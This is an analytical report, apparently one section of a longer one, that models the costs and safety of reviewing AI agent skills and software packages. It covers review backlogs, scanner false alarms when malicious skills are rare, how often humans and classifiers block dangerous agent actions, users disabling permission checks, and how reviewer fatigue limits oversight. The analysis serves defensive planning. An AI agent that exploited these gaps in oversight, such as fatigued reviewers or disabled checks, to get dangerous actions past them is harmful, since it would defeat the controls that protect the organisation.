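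Updates can add far more work than the first reviews. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, followed 584 Python packages that a multinational software company used. The packages had 1,596 new releases in 37 days, or about 27 per package per year. If the 1,000 requested items changed that often, re-reviewing them would take another 9,000 hours a year. Skills may change less often, because only 41% of ClawHub's listings had more than one version in June. If each item had two updates a year, the extra work would be 667 hours.

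The company could also scan every update and read only those that raise an alarm. The detector that Montaruli and colleagues built flagged 46 of the 1,596 releases, and all 46 were harmless. Reading those 46 for 20 minutes each takes about 15 hours, compared with 532 hours for all 1,596. But nobody attacked these packages during the trial, so we can't tell from it whether the detector would have caught an attack.

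### How long requests wait

A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than reviewers finish them. Nine reviewers who spend 40 hours on each assessment complete about 382 a year. If 951 requests arrive each year, the backlog grows by about 570 a year, and a request made after one year would wait roughly 18 months. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which proposes a cap on the material sent to human reviewers, uses the same reasoning. The cap keeps reviewers from being overloaded but doesn't by itself keep the wait short.

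Waits become long even before a team reaches its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, use a standard formula for the average wait before a review starts:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of time the team is busy, and c² measures how much review times vary. Suppose a review takes a week on average and c² is 1. The average wait is then four weeks if the team is busy 80% of the time, nine weeks at 90% and 19 weeks at 95%. Reviewers' spare time keeps waits short, so cutting staff because some reviewers are idle would make waits longer.

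Congestion can also make reviews less careful. In the model, each minute spent on one item delays all the others, so a sensible reviewer skips more of the items that seem fairly safe. In one example, as riskier items become more common and the queue gets longer, the reviewer goes from skipping items with less than an 11% chance of error to skipping those with less than 33%. Similarly, some practitioners told Salerno and colleagues that they skipped reviews when they were short of time.

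Having AI draft the reviews can make waits longer. In another of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of tasks come back for long corrections. Those corrections make waits longer than they would be without AI, unless the team would be busy more than about 76% of the time doing the work by hand.

### Screening when malicious items are rare

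Liu and colleagues confirmed that about 16 in 10,000 skills were malicious, so the true rate is at least that high. Among 10,000 skills, a scanner with an assumed sensitivity of 60% and specificity of 90% would catch about 10 of the 16 malicious ones and miss about 6. It would also flag 10% of the 9,984 harmless ones, producing about 998 false alarms. Reading every flagged skill for 20 minutes would take 336 hours, or 35 hours for each malicious skill found.

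The assumed specificity may be too high. Xiong and Zhang tested a language-model scanner that had a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 81%, though their test covered more than malice. A specificity of 81% would mean about 1,870 false alarms.

| Malicious items per 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (an attack campaign) | 600 | 400 | 900 | 40% |
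| 100 | 60 | 40 | 990 | 5.7% |
| 16 (the measured minimum) | 9.6 | 6.4 | 998 | 1.0% |
| 1 (a curated source, assumed) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.06% |

Moving from the public registry to the curated source cuts the misses from 6.4 to 0.4. To do as well on the public registry, the scanner would need a sensitivity of 97.5%, higher than any scanner achieved on the confirmed malicious skills. But nobody seems to have measured the rate for curated sources, and Liu and colleagues did not study official collections.

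The curated source does not reduce false alarms, because nearly all alarms come from harmless items. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) describes the same problem in network monitoring, where even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm the people who check each alert.

Montaruli and colleagues measured the same trade-off on PyPI. About 92,000 releases over 37 days included 216 known malicious ones, or 24 in 10,000. At the setting the researchers chose for the software company, the detector caught 196 of the malicious releases and raised 9,152 false alarms. A stricter setting caught 180, with 781 false alarms, and an even stricter one caught only 92, with 81 false alarms.

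PyPI's maintainers can spare about 20 minutes a week to review alerts, and a quick look at each one takes about a minute. They could therefore have time for only the setting that misses more than half of the malicious releases. They abandoned an earlier scanning project after two years because of false alarms.

### Approving actions

Suppose agents propose 20 dangerous actions. At the rates Anthropic measured, a person blocks 13.6% of them, stopping about 3 and missing about 17. A classifier blocks 89%, stopping about 18 and missing about 2. A person who has already answered 50 or more prompts blocks about 5%, stopping about 1 and missing about 19.

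These figures assume that every action is checked, but users start a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks off. If a quarter of the dangerous actions happen in those sessions, 18 go through when a person does the checking and about 7 when the classifier does. Turning checks off therefore matters much more when the check is good. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, people often turn checks off to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session, so a classifier that rarely interrupts may also lead them to leave checks on in more sessions.

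Prompts also take time. In the experiment with 80 volunteers, the median time for a conventional prompt was 16 seconds, and at that rate 100 prompts a day take about 27 minutes. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). That may overstate the benefit, because the most productive users may have been the first to adopt auto mode.

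A reviewer might catch more dangerous actions if given fewer to review. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 actions, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the reviewer received every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when a model sent only the riskiest 64% of actions. Without the assumed fatigue, sending everything would be safest. Anthropic's testers did get worse over time, but unlike the simulated reviewer, they were far from perfect at the start.

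### Four policies compared

The same company could let staff use anything (open use), allow only items from established suppliers (strict list), or review every request. It could also review only the registry items that ask for the broadest access, and allow other registry items and everything from established suppliers without review (ranked review).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a year | 500 for established suppliers' items, 500 for registry items | Assumed |
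| Malicious items from established suppliers | 1 in 10,000 | Assumed |
| Malicious registry items | 16 in 10,000 | Measured minimum |
| Registry items with broad access | 25% | Measured by text matching on ClawHub |
| Share of malicious registry items that are in this group | 80% | Assumed |
| Time per review | 20 minutes | Assumed, within the measured range |
| Malicious items that reviewers catch | 80%, with no harmless items refused | Assumed |
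| Staff who use an item anyway when refused or told to wait | 20% | Assumed |
| Work lost by each person who waits | 2 hours | Assumed |
| Work lost by each person who goes without | 10 hours | Assumed |

Under the strict list, 400 of the 500 people who wanted a registry item go without and lose 4,000 hours between them. The other 100 use one anyway. Under ranked review, 125 items need a review, which takes 42 hours in total, and the 100 people who wait lose another 200 hours between them.

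| Policy | Hours spent or lost a year | Malicious items in use a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open use | 0 | 0.85 |
| Ranked review | 242 | 0.44 |
| Review of every item | 1,933 | 0.31 |
| Strict list | 4,000 | 0.21 |

Each policy in the table is safer than the one above it but takes more work, so the best choice depends on how much harm a malicious item does. If we measure that harm in hours of work too, a policy's total is the hours it takes plus the number of malicious items it lets through times the harm from each. With these inputs, open use has the lowest total if a malicious item does less than about 590 hours of harm, or about four months of one person's work. Ranked review has the lowest total from there to about 12,600 hours, review of every item up to 21,500, and the strict list above that.

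Published models use similar forms. *The Design and Demonstration of an Actor-Based, Application-Aware Access Control Evaluation Framework* (2013) first checks whether an access-control scheme can safely do what an application needs, then compares the burdens of schemes under the expected use. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) assigns a penalty of 1 for failing to approve a lawful request and tries six penalties for a wrong approval. Two of the methods it tested prevented every forbidden effect, so they would rate equally on prevented harm alone. But agents completed 71 lawful tasks under one and only 10 under the other, which often failed to return a usable decision.

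In Turan's model, letting through an action that should be blocked always counts as 50 times as bad as a false alarm. At that ratio, the best policy was to send almost everything to a person, though Turan notes that a less extreme ratio would change this. These models support the structure of the comparison but not its particular numbers.

### Assumptions that change the ranking

The next table changes one assumption at a time and gives the harm per malicious item, in hours, for which each policy is cheapest.

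| Change | Open use | Ranked review | Review of every item | Strict list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 590 | 590 to 12,600 | 12,600 to 21,500 | Above 21,500 |
| Broad access is no sign of malice | Below 1,900 | 1,900 to 4,100 | 4,100 to 21,500 | Above 21,500 |
| Reviewers catch 55% | Below 860 | 860 to 10,500 | Never | Above 10,500 |
| A refusal costs 4 hours | Below 590 | 590 to 5,900 | Never | Above 5,900 |
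| Half of the people refused under the strict list use the item anyway | Below 590 | 590 to 12,600 | Above 12,600 | Never |
| Half of the people waiting under review of every item use it anyway | Below 590 | 590 to 16,300 | Never | Above 16,300 |
| 10% of registry items are malicious | Below 9 | 9 to 261 | Never | Above 261 |

Reviewing every item is the least robust choice. It loses its advantage if reviewers catch only 55% of malicious items, the share that six people with security roles found in the mock registry of tool servers. Once slow reviews lead about 40% of people to stop waiting, more malicious items are in use than under ranked review, even though the company spends far more time on reviews.

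Re-reviewing every update at the rate of the Python packages would add 9,000 hours to reviewing every item and 1,125 hours to ranked review. The strict list would then be safer than reviewing every item and take fewer hours, provided the company accepts established suppliers' updates automatically. The calculation leaves out any harmful updates that the extra reviews would catch, and the SolarWinds case shows that accepting updates automatically has its own risk.

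The strict list depends on people obeying it. If more than about a third of people who are refused an item use it anyway, the list is less safe and more burdensome than reviewing everything. In the small interview study of blind and low-vision professionals, five of the eight people under a ban ignored it. But the calculation doesn't account for the lower risk from items used on private laptops.

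The case for the strict list is strongest during an attack campaign. When one registry item in ten is malicious, the list results in the fewest hours lost overall if a malicious item causes a loss of more than about 260 hours, or six or seven weeks of one person's work. A company that normally uses ranked review could therefore switch to its list alone when a registry reports a campaign, and switch back afterwards.

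A company that effectively limits what admitted items can reach can use a more permissive policy, because each malicious item does less harm. The limits also protect the company if it has misjudged how many items are malicious or how accurate its reviewers are.

A company can replace several assumed values with its own measurements. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known bad examples into the approval queue to measure the share that reviewers catch. It also recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and pausing low-priority agents when the load exceeds it. Network logs can show some of the people who use an item after a refusal. The harm from a malicious item is harder to estimate, because most incidents cost little and a few, like the theft from Binance, cost far more than average.
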